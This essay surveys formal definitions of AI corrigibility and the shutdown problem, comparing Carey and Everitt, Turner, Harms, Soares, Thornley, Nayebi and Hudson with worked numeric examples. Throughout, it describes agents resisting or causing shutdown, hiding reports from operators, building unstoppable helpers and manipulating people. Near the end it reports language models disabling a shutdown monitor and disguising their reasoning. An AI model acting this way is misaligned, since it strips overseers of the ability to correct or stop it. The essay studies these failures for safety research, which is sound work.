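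Defenders can also point out that some of the choices have testable consequences. "This piece of cheese" and "any cheese" predict the same behaviour in a grid with one piece, but an experimenter can swap the piece and see whether the behaviour changes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar test as future work, in which a true goal should still predict behaviour after the environment changes and a spurious one should not. Such tests answer many of the questions about cheese, but not the one about the 25% agent, because no further environment separates a perverse planner from a competent one with the opposite goal. It is therefore fair to call a claim "objective" if it says that one stated hypothesis about goals predicts a system's behaviour better than another, but the word is too strong for an unqualified claim that a system has a particular goal.

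Looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Xu and Rivera, who train a classifier on the internal activity of networks that got feedback only rarely and networks that got it all the time. They label the first group as goal-directed. The classifier may work well, but someone still had to decide which networks to use as examples of having a goal.

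Work on language models has mostly avoided these problems by giving the model its goal. Arghal and colleagues did this in their grid, but comparing a model's moves with the shortest path doesn't distinguish a model that isn't trying from one that can't find the way. Everitt and colleagues separate the two, according to Rajcic and Søgaard. They estimate a model's abilities in controlled settings, work out the best a system with those abilities could do on a task, and compare the model's behaviour with that. For example, a model that completes each half of a task 90% of the time when tested on it alone should complete the whole task about 81% of the time, if the halves are independent. If it completes the whole task only 40% of the time, it has abilities it isn't using.

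This applies the fifth test directly, since it requires no more competence than the model has. It also handles the stone, whose best possible performance is to stay where it is. But it measures how fully a model pursues a goal that the researchers chose. Many alignment researchers worry more about unintended goals that a model has learned. To look for those, they would have to decide for themselves which variables to watch and which utility functions to count as goals.

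## Corrigibility: definitions that disagree about the same agent

A goal-directedness score describes one system, though someone has to choose the variables first. Corrigibility also involves the people who might correct the system, so a definition has to describe what they know and how they behave. Researchers describe these people differently, so an agent can be corrigible by one published definition and incorrigible by another.

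### How one word came to carry several meanings

The alignment term dates from May 2014, when Robert Miles suggested "corrigible reasoning" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had asked on Facebook for help naming an idea. Miles meant "corrigible" in its dictionary sense, capable of being corrected. Yudkowsky later mistakenly believed he had coined the term himself, until another researcher found the thread.

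Soares and colleagues introduced corrigibility to the field in 2015 with lists of requirements, which later turned out to be hard to meet together. The lists were not a full definition. An agent must meet every requirement to be corrigible, but meeting them all might not be enough, and Soares and colleagues invited others to add more.

Others have added further meanings to "corrigibility", which the researcher Koen Holtman surveyed in 2021. The narrowest is that an agent doesn't resist when somebody tries to press its shutdown button. A perfectly corrigible agent in this sense never resists, although an agent that resists a little when somebody leans on the button by accident might be safer. A broader meaning is that the agent lets people change its goal. In a third meaning, the agent actively helps people work out what its goal should be. Holtman points out that this help is largely independent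 of accepting changes. An agent could ask good questions about what its programmers want and still refuse every update to its goal.

In 2017, Paul Christiano used "corrigibility" even more broadly, to mean a general disposition to help overseers stay informed and in control. Holtman found that none of Christiano's requirements resembled the earlier ones about shutdown buttons, which were about not obstructing overseers.

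Even a fixed requirement can be ambiguous. Many AI systems learn by maximizing a reward signal that a separate mechanism produces. We could describe such a system as having one permanent goal, to maximize the signal, which nobody would ever need to change. The problem of accepting new goals then seems to vanish. But we could also say that the mechanism contains the real goal, in which case the system has a reason to tamper with it. Another difficulty is measuring success by the distance between what people want and what the system has learned to want. The system can reduce that distance by learning, but also by manipulating people into wanting what it already pursues.

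Holtman eventually gave up trying to clear up the meaning of "corrigibility" and now mostly avoids the word in technical papers. Turner was more hopeful, and in 2020 proposed that everyone use the word for an AI that literally lets us correct it and doesn't manipulate us.

Commenters on Holtman's survey disputed whether anyone can formalize corrigibility at all. Holtman's 2019 paper constructs a "safety layer" and proves that the layer makes agents corrigible. Yudkowsky hadn't read the paper, but thought its abstract made very large claims. Turner had read about six pages and objected that the abstract sounded like a promise about how arbitrarily capable agents would behave once deployed. For Turner, corrigibility is a way of thinking in which an agent takes seriously that its motives may be flawed beyond repair, and therefore defers to people. Turner didn't know how to begin formalizing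 that.

Holtman replied that the paper defines six mathematical properties, five of them from 2015, proves them under stated conditions, and uses "corrigible" as shorthand for having all six. Holtman agreed about the humility and wouldn't know how to formalize it either.

Turner and Holtman disagreed less about the theorem than about what to call it. Turner writes POWER in capitals for a formal quantity and "power" for the ordinary idea, so that readers don't mistake a proof about one for a proof about the other. Holtman thought this departed too far from normal mathematical writing, and that people would complain about the mismatch between the two meanings however the word was typeset.

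One of Turner's questions did concern the formal property. Turner asked how the agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman answered that it shouldn't try, because nobody could trust a system to tell people from rocks in every emergency. Holtman's agent therefore stops for any press, and people accept an occasional accidental shutdown. The informal description "lets people switch it off" leaves open whether the agent should stop when a rock hits the button, but anyone writing the formula has to decide.

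### The shutdown problem as a diagram

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, complained that the field still lacked a formal definition of corrigibility and a common framework for comparing proposals. Their framework is a causal diagram, a set of variables with arrows showing which can affect which. Its core is a chain of five:

1. The agent makes a first decision, D₁.
2. The human asks the agent to shut down (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1).
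3. The agent makes a second decision, D₂.
4. The agent shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running.
5. The human ends up better or worse off, by an amount U.

In their running example, a chatbot can steer a conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave (D₁). If the user asks it to stop, it can comply or open a new chat window (D₂). Keeping the second decision separate from the shutdown itself allows for an agent that tries to comply but fails, for instance because it earlier created other agents that carry on its work.

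Carey and Everitt then define three properties. An agent is obedient if it would certainly shut down on request:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means that we set the request to "shut down" ourselves, whether or not this human would ever have made it. So an agent is disobedient if it would ignore the request, even if nobody ever makes it. A weaker version of the definition counts only requests that actually occur.

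The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever it is needed, which means whenever

E[U | what the human sees] < E[U if S = 0 | what the human sees].

The left side is the expected result of what the agent will actually do, and the right side is the expected result of shutting it down. A vigilant human may also press the button when there is no need.

An agent is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human at or above a neutral level of utility on average, E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

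Carey and Everitt's version of corrigibility, shutdown instructability, requires an agent to be obedient, cautious and certain to have a vigilant human. It concerns what happens, while Soares and colleagues in 2015 wanted an agent that doesn't *attempt* to manipulate anyone. Carey and Everitt chose behaviour partly because people can test it without looking inside the agent. Their definition also applies to an agent and a human jointly, so the same software can be shutdown instructable with an attentive operator but not with a careless one.

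They define two rival concepts. A shutdown aligned agent shuts down whenever shutdown is needed, whether or not anyone requests it. A non-obstructive agent leaves people at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if their values and behaviour change in specified ways. Turner had proposed non-obstruction in 2020 as the underlying reason for wanting corrigibility, and Michael Dennis had suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

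Every shutdown instructable agent is shutdown aligned, because a vigilant human requests shutdown whenever it is needed and an obedient agent complies. Either shutdown instructability or shutdown alignment, combined with caution, guarantees that the human does no worse than neutral on average.

The reverse implication, from shutdown alignment to instructability, needs four assumptions and yields only the weaker form of obedience. The agent must be cautious, must not always shut down, and must reliably control whether it shuts down. It must also be uncertain about what the human wants. Whenever the human has asked for shutdown or has not been vigilant, the agent must think it possible that shutdown is the better option. The result depends mostly on this last assumption. People sometimes argue that an AI with good intentions would obey us because it couldn't be sure it knew better, and the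 theorem supports this only while the AI remains unsure.

Carey and Everitt also prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. This condition excludes changes that would make a vigilant human miss a needed shutdown. The result partly confirms Dennis's suggestion. Shutdown alignment gives no such guarantee.

### Three agents and one button

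An example shows how far these definitions can diverge. Its agents, numbers and verdicts are new, but each verdict follows from Carey and Everitt's wording.

Suppose an AI agent cleans up a company's customer records every night. Letting it finish is worth +10 to the operator if its changes are sound and −20 if they would corrupt the records. Shutting it down is worth 0. A test report shows whether the changes are sound, and on one night in five the report is bad. If the operator sees a bad report, they always press the shutdown button. If they see a good report, or no report, they press it by mistake one time in ten.

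- Agent A shows the report and obeys every press.
- Agent B shows the report too, but ignores presses that the report proves to be mistaken. It shuts itself down whenever the report is bad.
- Agent C obeys every press but never shows the report.

The last column is for Agent C with the chance of corruption changed to one in two. The same change would not affect the verdicts on A or B.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C, harm 1 in 5 | Agent C, harm 1 in 2 |
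|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ensures vigilance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cautious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown instructable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Non-obstructive, if vigilance is preserved | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Average benefit per night | 7.2 | 8 | 3.6 | −4.5 |

Agent B does the most good and is the only agent that fails obedience. Its behavior shows that shutdown alignment and shutdown instructability are different properties. The theorem that would have guaranteed its obedience requires uncertainty, and Agent B has none because it has read the report.

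Agent B also obstructs. Suppose the operator learns that the customers object to any changes, so that the operator now loses 20 if the job finishes, whatever the report shows, and starts pressing the button every night. Agent A shuts down and the operator gets 0. Agent B, still following its old rule, ignores four presses in five, and the operator loses 16 a night on average. The definition holds the agent's rule fixed while the human's values change. One could object that an agent clever enough to recognize mistaken presses would also hear about the customers, but holding the rule fixed seems right if the worry is an agent that acts confidently on an outdated picture of what people want.

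Agent B gets a "yes" for vigilance even if its operator sleeps through the night. The definition compares shutdown with what the agent will actually do, and on bad nights Agent B will shut itself down anyway. The two outcomes are then the same, so shutdown is never "needed" and the sleeping operator counts as vigilant. Carey and Everitt use the same consequence in one of their proofs. In ordinary English, vigilance is a fact about a person, but under this definition it depends heavily on the agent.

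Agent C passes every definition when harm occurs on one night in five, though most readers would probably expect it to pass only obedience. The operator sees nothing whether or not there is harm, and on that information letting the agent run is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4, so the definition doesn't require a press. The verdict changes when the chance of harm exceeds one in three, because running the agent then has negative expected value even for someone who knows nothing else.

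Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. By their own formula, Agent C does this one night in five. Their sentence is true only if the information still visible already makes shutdown the better choice. They also note that the agent could still manipulate people in other ways if it did enough good to compensate, but Agent C does nothing to compensate and halves what the operator would have gained from Agent A. The mistake is easy to make because "vigilant" suggests someone who is hard to hide things from.

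The non-obstruction theorem doesn't detect the problem with Agent C either. If the operator counted corrupted records as a loss of 100 instead of 20, hiding the reports would hurt them, but they would also stop being vigilant, so the theorem doesn't cover that change. With Agent A, the operator would stay vigilant after the same change, because they still see every bad report and press.

### What the prose had left open

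People disagree about agents A and B depending on whether they think the button itself should count or the reasons for pressing it. Soares and colleagues' phrase "tolerates or assists" correction doesn't settle this, or who may press the button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) answers that a corrigible goal allows changes requested through designated channels. It also makes corrigibility a property of a goal, whereas Carey and Everitt apply it to a rule of behaviour paired with a particular human. To build such a goal, the designer has the agent predict the reward it would get if it could refuse updates without penalty, and bases its reward on that prediction even when it accepts them, so the agent gains nothing by refusing. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, this works for nearly any goal without loss of performance, and it produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds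 and in language models that were given the goal in a prompt.

Another choice is whether the definition uses the agent's actual habits or what the operator believes about them. Suppose Agent C shows the good reports and hides only the bad ones. An empty screen would then always mean that the records were about to be corrupted, so the definition would require the operator to press whenever the screen was empty. This would hold even if the operator had no idea that the agent behaved this way, because the definition combines what the operator sees with the agent's actual habits. An unsuspecting operator would therefore no longer count as vigilant, however rare the bad nights are. A definition based on the operator's beliefs about the agent would judge both versions of Agent C differently, and would presumably be easier to satisfy by lying.

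The prose also doesn't specify what to compare the agent with. Vigilance and non-obstruction compare it with shutting it down now, after its first decision has taken effect. Suppose a fourth agent moves the only copy of the records into its own memory, so that the operator loses 50 if it is shut down. Even corrupted records are better than that, so shutdown is never needed and the operator stops pressing the button deliberately. The agent still obeys the occasional accidental press, so it is obedient. It also ensures vigilance and obstructs nobody, yet the operator loses 1.4 a night on average and would be better off never having used it. Only caution, which compares shutdown with a fixed neutral level, excludes this agent, which is why Carey and Everitt need it as well as obedience and vigilance.

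The definitions of vigilance and caution both refer to U, what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is a difficulty, since somebody who could write U down could simply build an agent that maximizes it, and people wanted corrigibility because they expected to get U wrong. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Their definition is then a strict target for judging these methods, since it requires vigilance with probability 1.

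### Turner's count of possible corrections

*Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, Turner's attempt, avoids human values altogether. Turner informally calls a policy corrigible when it allows itself to be modified and doesn't manipulate the other player, and then measures how much influence the human could have over the policy that the AI ends up with:

Corrigibility = max I(human's policy now ; AI's policy at time *n*).

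I is the mutual information, in bits, given the current state and the AI's current policy. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the policies the human can think of. If the human can install any of eight policies, the score is 3 bits. If the AI disables the human first, the score is 0. A robot that just jumps left when the human jumps left gets no credit, because its policy doesn't change.

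To apply this to the three agents, we can treat shutdown as installing the policy "stay off". An operator who can choose to press always or never fully controls whether A or C stays on, so both get 1 bit. Agent B gets 0, because the report alone determines whether it stays on. Agent C's score is the same for any chance of harm, because the measure depends on what the operator *could* do, not on whether they have a reason to do it.

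Turner lists several things the formula doesn't account for. An AI could reliably install the opposite of whatever the human asks for and score well. It could kill the human just before installing exactly the policy they wanted. It could raise its score by accepting many trivial modifications. The formula also doesn't measure how much effort a correction takes.

Commenters found more problems. One imagined an AI that locks someone in a box with a computer that lets them reprogram the AI completely if they enter the right password. The AI counts as highly corrigible because entering that password is one of the things the person could do. Turner had anticipated this kind of problem and limited the human to "cognitively accessible" policies, but that concept is itself informal, and the commenter doubted that it was easy to define.

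Another commenter supposed that there are 10³⁰ good policies for the AI and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Free choice among the good policies scores about 100 bits, compared with about 166 for the bad ones, even though most of us would prefer to choose among the good ones. The commenter suggested weighting changes by how much people care about them, which would make the score depend on human values again.

In Turner's toy example, an AI and a human disagree about whether to paint a room red or blue, and the AI can persuade, manipulate or force the human. The game's rules specify that manipulation sometimes overrides whatever the human does, while persuasion leaves the human some policies that ignore it. The formula therefore correctly gives the manipulator a lower score. But a commenter objected that somebody first had to decide which actions were manipulation, and that a capable AI would look for a manipulative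 action they forgot to list.

Turner replied that the post was never meant as a solution, and in December 2021 added a note calling it an interesting way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility. In the post's conclusion, Turner had already warned that the quantity would be unsafe for a smart AI to maximize, and claimed only that it captures "some easily-definable shard of the intuitions behind corrigibility". That seems fair, since the quantity measures whether people can change the AI, which is only one part of Turner's informal definition. The other part is manipulation, and how that is handled depends mostly on whoever writes the model.

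### Harms's formula and its minus sign

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, argued in 2024 that corrigibility is a single, simple property and that the separate requirements proposed in 2015 are fragments of it. Harms's attempt to formalize it starts from power, meaning that someone's actions make the world go the way they want.

In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite food 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. A meal chosen without regard to her tastes is worth 13.3, and her power is the difference, about 31. With perfectly reliable servants it rises to about 57. But if the servants read her face and always bring pizza, her power is zero even though she gets what she wants, because her order has no effect on the meal. Agent B is like these servants, since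 it serves the operator's interests and disregards the button.

To get this result, Harms imagines that Alice's order and her real tastes come apart. The formula draws two sets of tastes, *v* and *v′*, at random:

power = average value, by *v*, of the result when she orders by *v* − average value, by *v*, of the result when she orders by *v′*.

In both terms her face shows *v′*. The corrigibility of an AI's policy is then how much it raises her power compared with an AI that does nothing, multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 for how similar her values remain to what they would have been under the inactive AI. This factor is meant to discourage brainwashing.

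Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong. It discourages an AI from helping people improve their values, even by discussing philosophy with them. It doesn't cover cases where the AI is mistaken about the world or the person it serves has died. A reader added that the AI couldn't protect people from manipulation by others, because that would also change their values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The same reader had already doubted earlier promises that corrigibility would let researchers avoid having to understand human values, and thought the formula supported this doubt because it relied on distinguishing good influence from bad, which is an unsolved problem. Harms conceded that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them.

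In 2025 Harms reported a much worse fault, which none of these warnings covered. To illustrate it, suppose a different menu has ten dishes, each equally likely to be Alice's favourite. Her favourite is worth 100 to her and the others 0. The kitchen also has gruel, which is worth −100 to her whatever her favourite is. Alice always orders her favourite.

Obedient servants bring whatever she orders, so the first term is 100. The second term is 10, because *v′* has the same favourite as *v* one time in ten. Her power is the difference, 90.

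Now suppose the servants bring gruel if her order matches her face, and bring what she orders otherwise. The first term falls to 80, because order and face match one time in ten. In the second term they always match, so it is −100, and subtracting it adds 100. Her power is now 180, twice as much as with obedient servants. But Alice's actual orders match her tastes, so she gets gruel every night.

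By the same reasoning, a capable AI maximizing Harms's measure would obey people only in situations that rarely arise, and would otherwise make the world as bad as possible according to the widest range of values. Harms considered deleting the subtracted term, but an AI with unclear instructions might then gather power until somebody clarified them. Harms recommended discarding the formula and keeping it as a cautionary tale.

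Writing the formula down was not enough to expose this fault. The formula was public for over a year, and none of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the problem, though few had checked the mathematics closely. Harms found it while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. Nobody could have found it from the prose idea of power alone, because the prose has no quantities to subtract.

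## Shutdown requirements that are hard to meet together

Requirements for a shutdown button can conflict, as the requirements for a measure of information did. Even if each requirement is sensible and exactly stated, there may be no agent that meets them all.

### Five requirements for one button

Soares and colleagues ran into this in 2015, when they reduced corrigibility to a very small problem. Their agent takes one action, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then takes a second action. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for its normal job, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards it for shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U with five properties:

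1. If somebody presses the button, U rewards shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build helpers or successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The simplest attempt to meet these requirements uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the finished job is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change takes effort that reduces the value of the finished job to 9. The table shows the agent's expected score.

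| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets a reward of 0 for shutting down, it guards its shutdown button against being pressed. If the reward is 20, it tries to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do this by deliberately causing harm until somebody reacts. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If tampering carried no penalty, the reward would have to be exactly 10.

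A reward that is right at first can become wrong later. If the agent discovers a way to make the job worth 30, a reward of 10 is too low, and the agent again has a reason to guard the button.

Soares and colleagues don't favor adding penalties for tampering, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to installing a cooling element next to a toaster's heating coil to stop it from burning bread.

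### Compensating the agent for a press

A better idea is to adjust the reward automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI could respond by taking control of the detonator, or of the person, so Armstrong wanted it to be indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the function is

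U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where a₁ is the agent's first action and

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁].

The second part of f cancels the reward the agent expects from shutting down, and the first part replaces it with the reward the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. In the example, leaving the button alone now scores 10, and tampering to make a press more or less likely scores 9, regardless of the original reward for shutting down. The agent won't give up even a tiny amount of reward to change the chance of a press, and it still shuts down after one.

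Soares and colleagues found two failures in this approach. To see the first, suppose the job is worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent scores each action by the expected value of the job *given that the button isn't pressed*, and with the arm in place, no press means heads. Building the arm therefore scores 10. In effect, the agent treats arranging a press after tails as a way to prevent tails. Building the arm violates the third requirement. For the same reason, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates the second.

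The other failure is that the agent may build helpers that don't shut down on command. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines stop on command would lower the value of the job from 10 to 9.99. Even if U_S counted unstoppable machines as a loss of 1,000 after the button is pressed, f would grow by 1,000 to compensate. The agent would therefore leave out the ability to stop, because including it would lower the value by 0.01.

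Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable if the agent reasoned about what the arm causes instead of what an unpressed button indicates, but they were less hopeful about the machinery. Read strictly, the fifth requirement is that the agent behave exactly like a U_N maximizer until somebody presses the button. Such an agent wouldn't spend anything on brakes, although the fourth requirement is that it should. This conflict was hard to see because the word "otherwise" doesn't specify how much of the job's value the agent should give up to keep its helpers stoppable. Requiring it to give up as much as it takes doesn't work either, since the agent might then spend all its time rechecking the brakes.

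### Three theorems about preferences

One could still hope that the trouble comes from utility functions. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. In the first, an agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
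- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't mind tampering as such, only what follows from it.
- It doesn't care if probability moves between two prospects that it finds equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a better chance of getting what it prefers.

If such an agent prefers what happens when the shutdown button isn't pressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one. To be safe, it would need to have no preference between the two outcomes.

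The second theorem shows how rarely that can happen. It keeps the conditions about other options and transitivity and adds completeness, which requires that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a run that can be short or long. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among runs of the same length.

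Suppose the agent has no preference between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3. By completeness, it ranks them exactly equal. It prefers a long run with 4 facts to a long run with 3, so by transitivity it also prefers the long run with 4 to the short run with 3. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference about whether people switch it off.

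The third theorem concerns patience. It lets tampering have a cost, which one might hope would deter the agent. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which is hardly an extreme degree of patience. Suppose also that it sees no difference between shutting down now and spending one more step finding nothing. Then it prefers

0 facts, then 101, then shutdown

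to

50 facts, then shutdown.

One agent will give up 50 facts now to avoid shutdown at the next step. A more patient agent, willing to trade 100 facts now for 101 later, would give up 100. The cleaning robot that covered its switch only when the job was long enough illustrates the same trade-off. Useful agents have to accept losses now for gains later, and the larger the losses they accept, the more they will give up to control the shutdown button.

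Before these theorems, someone could believe both that a useful agent cares how well it does and that it needn't care when people switch it off. More careful definitions of "useful" or "not caring about the button" wouldn't have revealed a problem, since each idea is clear enough by itself. They conflict only when combined with completeness and the other conditions, which few people would have known they were assuming. The proof narrows the mistake down to a short list of beliefs, though it doesn't show which one is false.

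### Using the theorems to search

Thornley uses that list as a guide. An agent that will certainly not tamper must violate at least one of the conditions, so for each condition we can ask whether developers could train a useful agent that violates it, and whether doing so would help prevent tampering.

| Condition to give up | What that would mean | Thornley's assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking one step ahead | The agent can't plan | Hard to see how it could be useful |
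| Preferring better chances | The agent doesn't try to make good results likelier | It wouldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Transitivity, or indifference to moving probability between equals | Irregular preferences | Perhaps possible, but it is hard to see how it would help |
| Not minding tampering | Developers train in an aversion to tampering | Natural, but nobody could be sure that the aversion was general or strong enough |
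| Ignoring what else is on offer | Utility indifference | Some promise, but it has the faults found in 2015 |
| Patience | The agent values early results more | Promising, but it costs usefulness |
| Completeness | The agent's preferences have gaps | Under investigation |

No row of the table was a clear success. An aversion to tampering is in doubt because there are many ways to tamper. If developers punish an agent for blocking the shutdown button, it may learn only not to block buttons, and it could still build a decoy.

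Thorstad disputes this row. The first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request can change what the agent does, as when a dog drops something disgusting that it wants to eat because it has been told to. After a request, tampering also means disregarding what somebody wants, so an agent that cares about people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to it. The request is also evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. In Thorstad's view, developers would need to train a special aversion to tampering only if the agent were already inclined to ignore such requests. The two now disagree about that one condition, which Thornley's argument doesn't establish and Thorstad doesn't rule out.

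### Giving up completeness

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), uses the last row. It calls for agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Lacking a preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. For example, someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between either of them and pistachio. If they valued plain mint and pistachio equally, adding the chips would make them prefer the mint.

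Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random. With some further conditions, when the options leave the same run lengths possible, such an agent ranks them by adding up how good each would be at every possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. In the button example, tampering makes the long run worse and the short one no better, so the agent leaves the button alone.

The trader from the fruit example could exploit these gaps too, by getting the agent to trade mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. A designer only needs this to be possible, though some philosophers consider it irrational.

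*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tried the idea on simple agents in a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents with neural networks and to a language model. The neural-network agents were tested on 200 unfamiliar grids, and the language model answered multiple-choice questions about such grids. The agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Training lowers their reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length and hides their earlier choices from them, so they learn to choose at random.

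Grid agents trained with two algorithms scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with ordinary training. The language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. An even split between two lengths gives a neutrality of 1, and choosing one of them about 79% of the time gives 0.75.

"Useful" here refers to the share of coins that an agent collects out of those available in the run length it chose. Suppose a coin worth 2 is within reach, and one worth 4 is reachable only after delaying shutdown. A perfectly neutral agent delays half the time, averages 3 and scores 1.0 for usefulness. An ordinary agent would always delay and get 4. Thorstad objects that the neutral agent's loss has no upper limit, since the distant coin could be worth 400. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would better match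 the ordinary idea of usefulness, but an agent that maximized them would have to prefer the longer run, which is what they are trying to prevent.

*Corrigibility Transformation* also objects that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. For example, it might give up one fact in a short run that is almost certain to happen in exchange for two facts in a long run that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, if both count on the same scale.

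Others give up the third requirement instead. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI whose goal is to be shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. The essay argues that the danger of such an AI manipulating people into pressing the button is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared.

### Five objectives in order

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces a single reward with five weighted objectives, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. For example, if the task has a weight of 1 and can score anything from −10 to 10, waiting might have a weight of 50 and score +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that acts without approval then loses 100 points, and it can regain at most 20 of them by doing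 the task better.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy for a single decision meets every requirement except the fourth, which doesn't arise in a single decision. Over many steps, the agent can create other agents, and the proof covers the fourth requirement by stipulating that these agents inherit the same objectives.

The many-step theorem, though, assumes that the margin by which each safety objective outweighs the lower ones exceeds a bound that rises with the agent's patience. The smallest margin is less than the fourth objective's weight, while the bound is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, where γ is the discount rate. No choice of weights can satisfy this unless γ is below 1/9, in which case a result ten steps away counts for less than a billionth of an immediate one. The theorem therefore doesn't avoid Thornley's trade-off between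 patience and shutdown, because it covers only very impatient agents.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. Those environments include an action that permanently replaces the reward with a higher one, and catastrophes that the reward mistakenly scores as good. But Nayebi's weighted sum is also a single number, so separating the objectives can't fully explain why the construction avoids this result. What the objectives score and which actions the model allows must also matter. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no program can determine in every case whether the new version will ever misbehave, although a program can feasibly check a limited number of steps.

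### Rewarding a prediction

Rubi Hudson presented the *Corrigibility Transformation* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. As a formula, the reward it gives for an action is

predicted value of the action if the agent freely refuses shutdown + δ if it accepts,

where δ is a small bonus and the prediction uses the original goal. Suppose again that the job is worth 10, or 9 if the agent first disables the shutdown signal, and that the signal otherwise arrives half the time.

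| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the job, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the job, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

The agent goes straight to the job and accepts shutdown. It receives its reward when it chooses, before anything happens, so it has no patience. Because the prediction includes long-run effects, this impatient agent can make the same choices as a patient one. This gets around Thornley's trade-off, but it depends on good predictions. The proofs also assume that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has, and that every other way of blocking the signal has at least a small disadvantage.

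In Hudson's first experiment, an agent in a grid had to cross a tile that sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one environment and 92% in another. Acceptance stayed below 10% for all four alternatives, which included rewarding agents for accepting and making refusal impossible. Agents that couldn't refuse often disabled the signal first. When there was no legitimate signal, the transformed agents always reached their target.

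Three language models then got coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt also included the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated 92% of the time, which the theory predicts because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. Nobody trained these models on the new reward, and a prompt describing it may work partly by hinting that disabling the monitor is unwelcome.

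The table compares the proposals with the requirements from 2015.

| Requirement | Utility indifference | Same-length preferences | Five ordered objectives | Corrigibility transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Don't prevent a press | Fails after good news | Yes, if tampering has a cost | Yes | Yes, if prevention has a cost |
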